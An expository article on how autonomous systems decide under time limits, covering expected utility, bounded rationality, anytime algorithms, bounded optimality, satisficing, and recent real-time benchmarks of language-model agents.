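# How Autonomous Systems Should Decide When There Is No Time to Weigh Every Outcome

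## What makes it impossible to weigh every outcome in time?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and trading programs. Such systems often have to act within seconds or fractions of a second, which is too little time to work out what each option would lead to. People face the same difficulty, and much of the theory of how to choose well despite it predates these systems. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed it from the mid-twentieth century onward, mostly for human decisions, and computer scientists took it up when they began to build programs that had to act under time limits.

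In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options, whether a person, a firm or a program. Analyses usually start with an ideal agent that has unlimited time.

### The calculation an ideal agent would perform

A decision problem has four parts: the options open to the agent, the outcomes each option might lead to, the probability of each outcome given the option, and the value of each outcome. The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set these parts out in a form that still serves. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

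EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × V(s), summed over every outcome s that option a might lead to.

The ideal agent computes this sum for every option and chooses the one with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can either brake in its lane or swerve into the next one. Braking ends safely with probability 0.95 (value 0) and in a minor collision with probability 0.05 (value −40), so its expected utility is −2. Swerving ends safely with probability 0.9 (value 0) and in a serious collision with probability 0.1 (value −100), so its expected utility is −10 and the car should brake.

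John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among gambles with known odds satisfy certain consistency axioms will choose as though maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to events without objective odds, such as horse races, where the probabilities express the agent's own beliefs. But as Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage's axioms require consistency but not accuracy. The probabilities a car's software assigns to where a pedestrian will step next could therefore be consistent with one another and still all be wrong.

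Some rules require less information. Under the max-min rule, which Simon also lists, the agent assumes each option will have its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The agent doesn't need probabilities for this, but it still needs a full list of outcomes and a way to rank them.

Three things can stop a real agent from carrying out such calculations. There may be too many outcomes to compute, some outcomes may be missing because neither the agent nor its designers thought of them, or the agent may have to act before the calculation ends. Each problem can occur without the others. Correspondence chess has an enormous number of continuations, but none are missing from the list, and players have days for each move. A regulator approving a new chemical may have years to study a manageable list of known effects and still miss an important effect that isn't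 on it. A car with two options and a tenth of a second to choose has a simple calculation but hardly any time to do it. Faster processors would help with the chess and the car, but they would not help the regulator find the missing effect.

### A deadline of 0.93 seconds

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) first detects an obstacle 30 m ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 16.1 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 225/14). That leaves 13.9 m, which the car covers in 0.93 s. Everything that must happen before the brakes take effect, including recognising the obstacle and choosing between braking and swerving, has to fit into that time. If braking starts at 1.2 s instead, only 12 m remain and the car hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s, half its original speed.

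The case contains two kinds of time pressure. With a hard deadline, an action keeps its full value until a fixed moment and then loses it all, as a sealed bid does when the auction closes. With decaying value, each moment of delay loses some value but no single moment is decisive, as when a surgeon treats a bleeding patient. For the goal of avoiding a collision by braking, 0.93 s is a hard deadline. For the goal of limiting the damage, value decays from then on. Braking that starts at 1.0 s leads to an impact at 3.9 m/s, and braking that starts at 1.5 s leads to one at 11 m/s. At 2.0 s the car arrives at full speed. Over this period, each further tenth of a second of delay adds about 9 percent of the car's initial kinetic energy to the impact. A designer who treats 0.93 s only as a cut-off after which nothing matters has therefore misdescribed the problem.

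While an autonomous car's software calculates, the car keeps moving, so continuing straight ahead is the option it takes by default. Kasenberg (2019) illustrates this in *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*, an essay named after a television character who deliberates so long over every moral choice that he does no good. In the example, a car turns a corner and meets a pedestrian. Swerving carries almost no risk and is plainly right, but a program that has to examine the moral consequences of every course of action may not reach that answer until the car has hit the person. Doing nothing has outcomes, probabilities and values like any other option, and an analysis that leaves it out will overlook the harm that deliberating can cause.

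### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose the car has 0.93 s to choose a plan of eight successive steps, with ten possible combinations of steering and braking at each step. There are 10⁸ such plans, and a computer that evaluates one per microsecond needs 100 s to evaluate them all. If other road users can respond in any of three ways at each step, every step has 30 branches, the total rises to 30⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹¹, and the same computer needs about 7.6 days. In 0.93 s, it could complete a search only four steps deep.

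Computer scientists call this a combinatorial explosion, because each added step multiplies the work. Faster hardware helps only a little. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 11 minutes to finish the eight-step search, and in 0.93 s it could search six steps ahead, compared with the slower machine's four.

Some tasks that look much easier than driving also involve too many combinations to check. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak observed that a truth table testing the consistency of 140 independent beliefs has about 1.4 × 10⁴² lines, one for each combination of true and false beliefs. No supercomputer could work through them in billions of years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats the example but mistakenly describes the figure as the number of pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a laptop could check.

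An agent may, however, need to examine only a small fraction of the possible outcomes. Simon estimated that eight chess moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He then looked for any line leading to a clearly won position, whether or not it was the best one, and found that he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. This is an early instance of what he later called *satisficing*, taking the first option that meets a set standard. The estimate was rough and the trial tiny, and Simon added that the saving depends on the game, chiefly on how many of the won positions a player can recognise as won. Planning software for vehicles can likewise discard hopeless plans early and merge plans that lead to the same position, though how much this saves depends on the road.

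Adding moral rules can also sharply increase the time a system needs to decide. Kasenberg built an algorithm that took explicit norms, written in a logical language, and looked for the behaviour that violated them as little as possible when they conflicted. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of norms. In a toy environment, it ran quickly with three or four norms but could take hours with seven or eight. These figures describe one research prototype in 2019 and do not indicate the speed of present systems, but they illustrate that even eight norms, a short list for a car, can be too many to weigh in time.

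Many planning and scheduling problems are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Nobody has an algorithm for these problems that is both exact and fast in every case, where "fast" means that the running time grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size. Whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Many researchers had also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false settings satisfy a certain kind of logical formula, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, although its time bound still grows faster than any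 polynomial. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that results which assumed the hypothesis have lost their support but have not been shown false. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so impossible for any fast algorithm unless P equals NP. These results concern worst cases, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could differ from NP while existing programs work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

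### Small worlds and large worlds

More computing cannot fix a list of outcomes that omits the decisive one. Simon remarked that the classical scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", since the agent must specify every outcome before it can value any of them. Decision theorists call it *unawareness* when nobody has thought of an outcome. Such an outcome is left out of the sum entirely, rather than included with a small probability as an unlikely one would be.

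Savage restricted his theory to small worlds because of this difficulty. In a *small world*, the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. In a *large world*, it lacks some of them. Savage illustrated the contrast with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* turns them into a test, under which a world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping. *Psychological AI* uses a looser definition, which requires the agent to know the possible states and their consequences perfectly but not their probabilities. Binmore's word "feasible" is ambiguous because it could refer to knowledge or to computation. No chess player can examine 10²⁴ lines of play, yet he holds that a game is a small world almost by definition. Chess is better described as a small world that is too big to compute.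 A busy street is a large world, and would remain one even with unlimited computing power.

Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. Binmore's explanation is that the axioms demand consistent judgements, which people do not start out with. They make snap judgements, check them against one another and revise them. Savage did this himself in Paris, when he learned that his answers to a set of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent. The probabilities that go into the formula therefore come from earlier reflection on everything the agent might learn. Nobody can complete that reflection in a large world, and 0.93 s is too little time even to begin it.

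In practice, agents draw up a short list of options and possibilities and decide as if it were complete. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* discusses the decision theorist James Joyce's view that such an agent tacitly commits itself to the claim that its preferences would stay the same if it considered more options and possibilities. For the braking car, the claim is that nothing left off the list, such as ice in the next lane or a cyclist hidden behind the obstacle, would change the choice. This assumption is often safe, but it can be wrong, and usually the designer makes it, long before the car meets the obstacle.

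### Rationality within limits

In 1955, Simon proposed revising the standard of rational choice to fit the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He called this *bounded rationality* in a 1957 book, and the term now means choosing well with limited time, information and computing power. He also proposed treating the agent's own limits as constraints of the problem, writing that what economists call the environment may lie partly "within the skin" of the organism. On this view, the speed of the car's processor is a constraint just as its braking rate is, and a plan that ignores either is equally defective.

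An agent can work within these limits in two ways, which Simon described in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). It can simplify its model of the world until it can compute the best option, but that option may be a poor choice in the real world. Or it can keep more of the world's detail and look for an option that is good enough, though that option may be well short of the best available.

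Some philosophers think agents should be held to an ideal standard despite their limits, and *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out the case for this view. Physicists begin with models that leave out friction, and a theorist of choice can likewise begin with an agent that has no limits and ask real agents to come as close as they can. If a child falls off a pier and an onlooker freezes for a moment from stress, it seems natural to say that acting at once would have been better, and that judgement makes no allowance for the stress. The opposing principle is that "ought" implies "can", so if no agent can finish the calculation, no agent ought to. The comparison with physics also has a weakness, because physicists put the friction back in later, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

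Much of this dispute seems to come from confusing a *criterion of rightness* with a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone could work it out in time. A decision procedure is the steps an agent goes through to choose an act. Maximising expected utility may be the correct criterion but a hopeless procedure. If a program needs 100 s to identify the best of its 10⁸ plans, the car hits the obstacle at 15 m/s. A fixed rule to brake at full force whenever an obstacle lies in the car's path within, say, 35 m requires no forecast of outcomes. In this case, the rule stops the car if the brakes respond in time, so it yields higher expected utility than searching for the best plan.

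A criterion nobody can apply in time gives an agent no guidance, as a defender of "ought implies can" may object, so the agent also needs a procedure. The criterion is still necessary for choosing among procedures. Simon makes nearly the same point about economics. To say that one way of deciding is more rational than another, a theorist usually has to construct a broader standard that both approximate. Comparing procedures takes a long calculation, which in a large world will be incomplete, but engineers can spend months on it before the car is on the road instead of having to finish it in 0.93 s.

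## How long should an agent think before it acts?

A fixed braking rule needs no deliberation once the car is on the road. Many systems do have some time to think, however, so they must decide when to stop thinking as well as what to do. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed including the time and effort of thinking in the calculation. He called the ordinary maximisation of expected utility "type I" rationality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his definition of type II rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player prefers a decent move now to a slightly better one in an hour if the improvement isn't worth the hour.

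### The value of computation

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a quantity that a program can estimate. The *value of computation* is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, which the agent weighs against the loss from delay. For example, a delivery robot might have a preferred route worth 10 and an alternative worth either 14 or 4, with equal probability. The alternative's expected value is 9, so the robot would not take it without further thought. One second of computation would reveal the true figure. Half the time it would be 14, and the robot would switch and gain 4. Otherwise the robot would keep to its first route and gain nothing, so the value of the computation is 2. The robot should think for that second only if the delay would reduce the value of the trip by less than 2.

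A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If the alternative route were worth either 9 or −100, the robot would be far more uncertain about it, but learning the true value would be useless because neither value would make the robot switch. An agent that works on whatever it is most unsure of can waste most of its time.

### Anytime algorithms and the best moment to stop

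Many conventional algorithms return nothing until they finish, so an agent can't stop them early and use a rougher answer. An *anytime algorithm* returns its best answer so far whenever something stops it, and the answer tends to improve with time. An anytime route planner, for example, starts with any tour of the cities on its list and keeps rearranging parts of it to make it shorter. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) lists signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and repair, and mobile robot control as areas where the optimal answer is impossible to compute or not worth computing.

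The *performance profile* of an anytime algorithm gives the quality to expect after each amount of running time. Engineers usually estimate it from many trial runs. An interruptible algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped, but a contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. A contract algorithm given 10 s may produce an excellent answer at 10 s and nothing usable at 9 s.

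An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 s, then restarting it for 2 s, 4 s, 8 s and so on, keeping the answer from the last completed run. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before the 8 s run ends at 15 s, the agent has only the answer from the 4 s run. After the first second, the last completed run always accounts for at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so the conversion slows the algorithm by at most a factor of four.

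With a known profile and a known cost of time, the best stopping time follows from a short calculation. Let the quality of the answer after t seconds be 1 − e^(−t), and let each second cost 0.2. The net value is then

N(t) = 1 − e^(−t) − 0.2t.

Quality grows at the rate e^(−t), quickly at first and then more slowly, while the penalty for delay grows at a steady 0.2 per second. Net value peaks when the two rates are equal, at e^(−t) = 0.2, which gives t = ln 5, or 1.61 s. By then the quality is 0.80 and the penalty 0.32, for a net value of 0.48. An agent that thinks for 3 s gets 0.35, and one that thinks for 5 s does slightly worse than if it had acted immediately with no answer.

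If there is a hard deadline at 0.93 s, as in the braking case, the net value is still rising when time runs out, so the agent should use all the time it has, and it obtains 0.42. The deadline removes more than 40 percent of the ideal thinking time but only 0.06 of the value, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. More generally, if each second of thinking subtracts c from the value, the agent should stop after ln(1/c) seconds. When c is 0.4, it should stop after 0.92 s, so the deadline no longer matters, and when c is 1 or more, it shouldn't deliberate at all.

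### Two stopping rules

Because problems differ, the average profile may fit the present one badly. An agent using fixed allocation chooses a running time before the algorithm starts and keeps to it, while an agent using monitoring tracks how the answer improves and revises the stopping time as it goes. Earlier monitors relied on profiles that engineers compiled beforehand, often by solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) introduced a monitor that needs no such preparation because it predicts performance from the current run alone.

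1. About every tenth of a second, it records the quality of the current answer.
2. It fits a curve to all the qualities recorded so far, using a shape that eventually flattens out.
3. It extends the curve to the latest time the agent would consider, and subtracts the cost of time at each point to forecast the net value.
4. It applies a stopping rule to the forecast, and either halts the algorithm or waits for the next check.

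They tried two rules in the last step. Under the one-step rule, the agent continues only if the forecast net value at the next check is higher than the present one. Under the longer-looking rule, it continues if the forecast is higher at any later point. When returns diminish steadily, the rules agree, because once the next step isn't worth taking, no later one is. They disagree when progress stalls and then resumes. Suppose the quality is 0.50 now and is forecast to be 0.51 at the next check and 0.80 at the fifth, with each check subtracting 0.02 from the net value. Under the one-step rule, the agent stops because the gain of 0.01 is less than the 0.02 subtracted. Under the longer-looking rule, it continues because the gain of 0.30 by the fifth check is more than the 0.10 subtracted. This works only if the fitted curve predicts the later rise, and a smooth curve will miss a sudden one.

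The first test was the travelling salesman problem, in which the algorithm seeks the shortest tour of a set of cities. With 50 to 90 cities, the rule that looked further ahead lost on average between 1.1 and 1.6 percent of the achievable value. An older monitor that also looked ahead, but used a compiled profile, lost between 1.8 and 3.7 percent. The one-step rule lost 14 percent with 50 cities and 37 percent with 90, and the older monitor without look-ahead lost between 34 and 57 percent. The second test was job-shop scheduling, in which the algorithm assigns tasks to machines. Those results are values obtained rather than losses, so higher is better. The rule that looked further ahead scored 119 on the smaller problems and 103 on the larger ones, while the one-step rule scored 114 and 97. The older monitor scored 116 and 96 with look-ahead, and 101 and 91 without it. Looking further ahead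 therefore helped a great deal with the tours but only a little with the schedules.

These figures depend on the penalty for time, which the researchers set so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end was obviously best. They also put the monitor on a small robot whose planner gradually found paths with a lower probability of hitting obstacles. The robot drove riskily between the boxes in an office when the penalty was high and went around them when it was low. Whoever sets the penalty therefore also determines how much risk of collision the robot will accept.

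### The regress objection

Estimating whether more thinking is worthwhile is itself thinking and takes time. The agent might first work out whether that estimate is worth making, but this takes time too and raises the same question again. An agent that insists on justifying every level of deliberation never acts, so to act it must stop at some level without the justification that type II rationality seems to require.

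In practice, engineers stop at the first level. Fitting a curve takes little time compared with searching for a tour, so a monitor that ignores the fitting time loses little. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that they have chosen the best monitor. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding exactly which computations to run is often harder than the original problem. A type II chess program would have to run the sequence of position evaluations that leads to the best move in the time allowed, and it could hardly identify that sequence without already having the results.

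Their reply begins by separating four notions of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, which no real agent can do outside trivial environments.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- A metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. This is how they interpret Good's type II rationality, and the regress objection applies to it.
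- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine and its environment.

*Bounded optimality* is a property of whole programs, so it doesn't require every single deliberation to be the best possible. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of the history that results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal program maximises V among all the programs M can run. Because the world keeps changing while the program computes, V already includes the effect of time spent thinking. The program therefore need not calculate how long to think.

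Russell and Subramanian answered this question for agents that run ready-made procedures in sequence. One of their examples has three procedures, which deliver an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 s, 0.5 after 5 s and 0.7 after 7 s. They proved that if the deadline is known, running the single best procedure that finishes in time is optimal. With 6 s available, that is the 5 s procedure. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. At a loss of 0.05 per second, this is the 7 s procedure, with a net value of 0.35.

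When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run a quick procedure first and a slower one afterwards. Suppose the deadline comes at 3 s with probability 0.6 and at 8 s with probability 0.4, and the agent gets a signal when it arrives. Running the 2 s procedure and then the 5 s one has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. The best single procedure, the 7 s one, has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

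The reply ends the regress for the agent at the moment of action. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one must be the best, whether or not anyone can identify it. The designers have to identify it, but they also have limited time and must decide when to stop comparing programs. An eight-megabyte computer can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian concede that they cannot name the best chess program among them.

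The regress matters much less at the design stage. Thirty days of design work is about 2.6 million seconds, or 0.0026 s per decision if the finished program makes a billion decisions. Russell and Subramanian also offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. They construct programs that meet this standard under any kind of time pressure, using repeated runs of increasing length much like those that make contract algorithms interruptible.

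Bounded optimality therefore describes well what designers should aim for, though it gives no rule for when to stop designing. Its more serious weakness is that it depends on E. Designers must list the environments and give each a probability, as if the world were a small one, and the best program for that list may do badly in environments that are not on it.

### Language models that must answer while the world moves

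A large language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and many recent models write pages of reasoning before they answer. In a language-model agent, the answer is an action, such as a mouse click or a trade. Every token takes time, so the length of the reasoning largely determines the delay before the agent acts. Most tests of these agents used to pause the environment while the model reasoned, but since 2025 several groups have kept it running.

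Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, sped models up by storing some of their numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, which also makes them less accurate. In a simulated share-trading task, an 8-bit model with 14 billion parameters took 801 ms per decision and earned 23.1 percent in a day. With a fifth of its layers in 4-bit form, it took 713 ms and earned 26.5 percent. With two fifths, it took 623 ms and earned only 12.9 percent, and with three fifths it earned nothing. A smaller model answered in 386 ms and lost money. In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a compressed model's win rate against its own full-precision version rose from 72.5 to 80 percent as its response time fell from 222 to 200 ms, then dropped to 12.5 percent at 178 ms. As in the worked example, performance peaked at an intermediate speed, which differed between tasks. The gains over the 8-bit versions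 were 7.5 points in win rate and 3.4 points in yield; the 80 and 26.5 percent presented as improvements in the abstract are the total win rate and yield. The trading data covered only two shares on one day.

Another approach is to run a fast and a slow model together. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three games that advanced after a set number of tokens whether or not the agent had moved. Their reactive agent answered briefly at every step, their planning agent reasoned at length before making several moves, and AgileThinker ran both kinds of model at once. Towards the end of each step, AgileThinker's fast model read the slow model's unfinished reasoning and the latest game state, then chose a move. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's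 fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When the time per step was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58.

A reasoning model on its own behaves like a contract algorithm. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek R1's reasoning at a token limit, it usually produced no usable move and scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the faster DeepSeek V3. In AgileThinker, the fast model can extract a move from incomplete reasoning, so the pair is interruptible. AgileThinker also won a trial on a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes, far longer than split-second control allows. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) also explores how a slow model's reasoning can help a fast one without making it wait.

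Late answers also do harm by leaving outdated decisions in place, as when a call recorder keeps running while a customer reads out card details. If the right decision changes 20 times in 120 s and a model is always right but 2 s late, the decision in force is wrong for 40 s, a third of the time. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) scored models by the share of time the decision in force was correct, averaged over update intervals from 0.5 to 8 s. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, was right 99.9 percent of the time if delays were ignored but only 49.5 percent of the time on this measure. Its median response took 2.35 s, far too slow for the braking car. Jev, a commercial model that returns quick structured decisions, answered in 0.23 s and scored 62.4 percent with delays ignored and 58.5 percent with them counted. Switching off reasoning raised the timed score of OpenAI's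 GPT-5.6 Terra from 52.1 to 55.5 percent but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 45.5 to 30.9 percent, because Luna's accuracy fell too far for faster answers to make up for it.

The best score, 69.5 percent, came from a fast model, Perplexity Decider, with Astra correcting its answers. Lin and Wang calculated this score from separate recordings, without running the two models together. They found that such pairs need a rule for which answer takes precedence. With updates every second, letting slow answers overwrite newer fast ones lowered one pair's score from 56.7 to 49.4 percent.

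Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured the effect of slowness more directly by running the same 100 visual games at different speeds. At very high reasoning effort, Astra passed 9 percent of them at normal speed, 48 percent at a sixteenth of that speed and 75 percent when the game paused for it. At low effort, it passed 8 percent at normal speed and 58 percent when the game paused. The extra reasoning therefore raised the pass rate by 17 points with pausing, but by only one point at normal speed. One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 out of 20.

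When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, its live pass rate rose from 9 to 31 percent. In one game, it wrote a script that located moving keys on the screen and clicked them within 200 ms. In effect, the model took on the designer's role in Russell and Subramanian's reply, using slow reasoning to write a fast program for when it had no time to reason.

More reasoning can even reduce success. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models at low and high reasoning effort on 50 web and game tasks. High effort helped all six when the clock was paused, but when the clock was running it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 to 8 percent. The best of the 12 models in the full test succeeded 44 percent of the time. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning mentioned the limit of 10 s per move, but the model kept rechecking its coordinates and took 12.5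 s over its first move.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to choose when to stop reasoning. The game continued while the model reasoned, new observations entered its reasoning as they appeared, and the time per step shrank as training went on. For comparison, they trained one copy of the model on a paused game and another to act within a fixed token budget. The table gives results for a version of *Frogger* not used in training, in which a frog must cross a busy road and return.

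| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Lost by not acting in time | Lost by a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Paused game | 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Fixed budget | 50 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned stopping | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Learned stopping | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

With ample time, the fixed budget did slightly better than learned stopping. Under heavy time pressure, the fixed budget forced the model to act on half-finished reasoning at every step, whereas the model that had learned when to stop could let some steps pass and answer others quickly. The method resembles bounded optimality, though Schneider and colleagues do not mention it, because training adjusts the whole program according to its results without calculating the value of each computation. Training may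 not have found the best program, and the experiments covered only one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two simple games. The method also requires trainers to slow the environment down at first, which they can do in a simulator but not on a road.

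## When is the first good-enough option the right one to take?

An agent that satisfices sets a standard, called its *aspiration level*, and takes the first option that meets it. Unlike the stopping rules for anytime algorithms, this method does not depend on a forecast of how much further computation would help.

### Simon's procedure

In his 1955 paper, Simon replaced the full scale of values with a cruder one, on which each outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might count any price from $15,000 up as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Choosing then takes four steps:

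1. The agent sets an aspiration level, or one level for each goal if it has several.
2. It examines options one at a time and checks whether every outcome an option might lead to meets the level.
3. It takes the first option that passes.
4. If satisfactory options are easy to find, it raises the level for later choices. If they are hard to find, it lowers the level or looks for options it had not considered.

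Suppose the car can either brake, with outcomes worth 0 or −40, or swerve, with outcomes worth 0 or −100. At an aspiration level of 0, neither option passes, because each might end in a collision. At −50, only braking passes. This agrees with the expected-utility calculation and uses no probabilities, but the agreement depends on how likely the collisions are. If swerving led to a serious collision only once in a million times, it would have the higher expected utility, but the procedure would still select braking.

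The procedure also spares the agent from weighing one goal against another. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon's answer to this objection was that the seller seldom has both offers at once. Buyers come one after another, and he must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. If several arrive on the same day, he takes the highest.

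Florian Artinger and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that sellers in a real market lower their aspiration levels over time. Of 628 used-car dealers, 97 percent set prices by some form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3 percent if the car had not sold after 24 days. Agents can also respond to failure by widening the search. Simon noticed this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

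### A search with a known cost

Suppose an agent examines options one at a time. Each is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, each look costs 0.02, and the agent cannot return to an option it has rejected. Let r be its aspiration level. The next option beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, the average margin is (1 − r)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. With no deadline, the best level is the one at which this gain equals the cost:

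(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so r = 0.8.

One option in five meets this level, so the search takes five looks on average, which reduces the net value by 0.10. The accepted option is worth 0.90 on average, leaving 0.80. Setting the level too high is much worse than setting it too low by the same amount. An agent that requires at least 0.95 needs 20 looks on average and ends with 0.58, while one that requires at least 0.65 ends with 0.77.

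A deadline changes the levels. If the agent has only three looks, it should accept anything on the third, so the level there is 0. That last look is worth 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 on average, so the agent should reject any option below 0.48 on the second. It can then expect 0.60 from the last two looks, so the level for the first look should be 0.60. Over all three looks, it can expect 0.66.

An agent that requires at least 0.8 on every look finds nothing acceptable 51 percent of the time and averages only 0.39. But the levels need not be exact. An agent that requires at least 0.5 on the first two looks and then takes the next option, whatever its value, averages 0.65.

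### Is satisficing a kind of optimising?

On one view, satisficing, or taking the first good-enough option, is always optimising once the resources used in searching are counted. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, attributes this view to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who held that bounded rationality is ultimately optimisation under constraints. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) applies it to software agents, which weigh the gain from further planning against the resources it would use, as in the stopping rules for anytime algorithms.

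Simon thought satisficing was a real alternative to optimising. He once told Gigerenzer that he wanted to sue people who turned his concept into another form of optimisation. His main reason is in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where he worked out the best price for the house seller to accept on each day. This is the sale price the seller can expect if he refuses today's offers and sets the best prices from tomorrow onward. The seller has to work backwards from the last day, as in the three-look search, which requires almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day. A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until he accepts one. Simon called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought it was what people can manage.

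The difference matters when the agent's information is wrong. Suppose an agent calculates that it should accept nothing below 0.8, but the options are really worth between 0 and 0.7. It will never find an acceptable option, and it loses 0.02 with each look for as long as it continues. A bumbling agent might also start at 0.8 but lower its level by 0.05 after each rejection. It averages 0.44 after subtracting those losses, compared with 0.53 for an agent that knows the true range and calculates the best level. If the options do run up to 1, the bumbling agent averages 0.77 and the calculating one 0.80, so the bumbling agent gives up little when the calculation is right. The steps still need to be large enough, because an agent that lowered its level by only 0.001 each time would lose 2.00 over its first hundred looks, more than any option is worth.

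Gigerenzer supports Simon's position with the theory of the second best, a result from welfare economics. When an agent cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting more of the others does not necessarily bring it closer to the best result. The agent that calculated 0.8, for example, had the right formula and the right cost of search but did worse than an agent that used neither. But the theorem shows only that approximation can fail, and small errors often do little harm. If the options run up to 0.95 instead of 1, an agent that keeps its level at 0.8 loses less than 0.01.

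Developers can sometimes work out beforehand when an agent should stop. *GainCtrl* (2026) describes a controller for language-model agents that make several attempts at a task. The controller predicts how much the current attempt could still gain and stops it when the prediction falls to a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the developers replayed complete recordings of other tasks, allowing from 1 to 15 attempts, and compared the loss of quality with the tokens saved. An agent with little time and an unfamiliar kind of task has no such recordings.

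An agent that is still learning what its actions pay needs an aspiration level it can reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a rule for repeated choices among actions whose payoffs the agent discovers by trying them. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its payoff is above or below the aspiration level. Suppose one action pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5. With an aspiration level of 0.55, only the first action has a positive score once the agent knows the averages, and the agent settles on it. With a level of 0.8, both scores are negative, and each new trial of an action lowers its score. The agent then keeps switching and spends 40 percent of its trials on the worse action.

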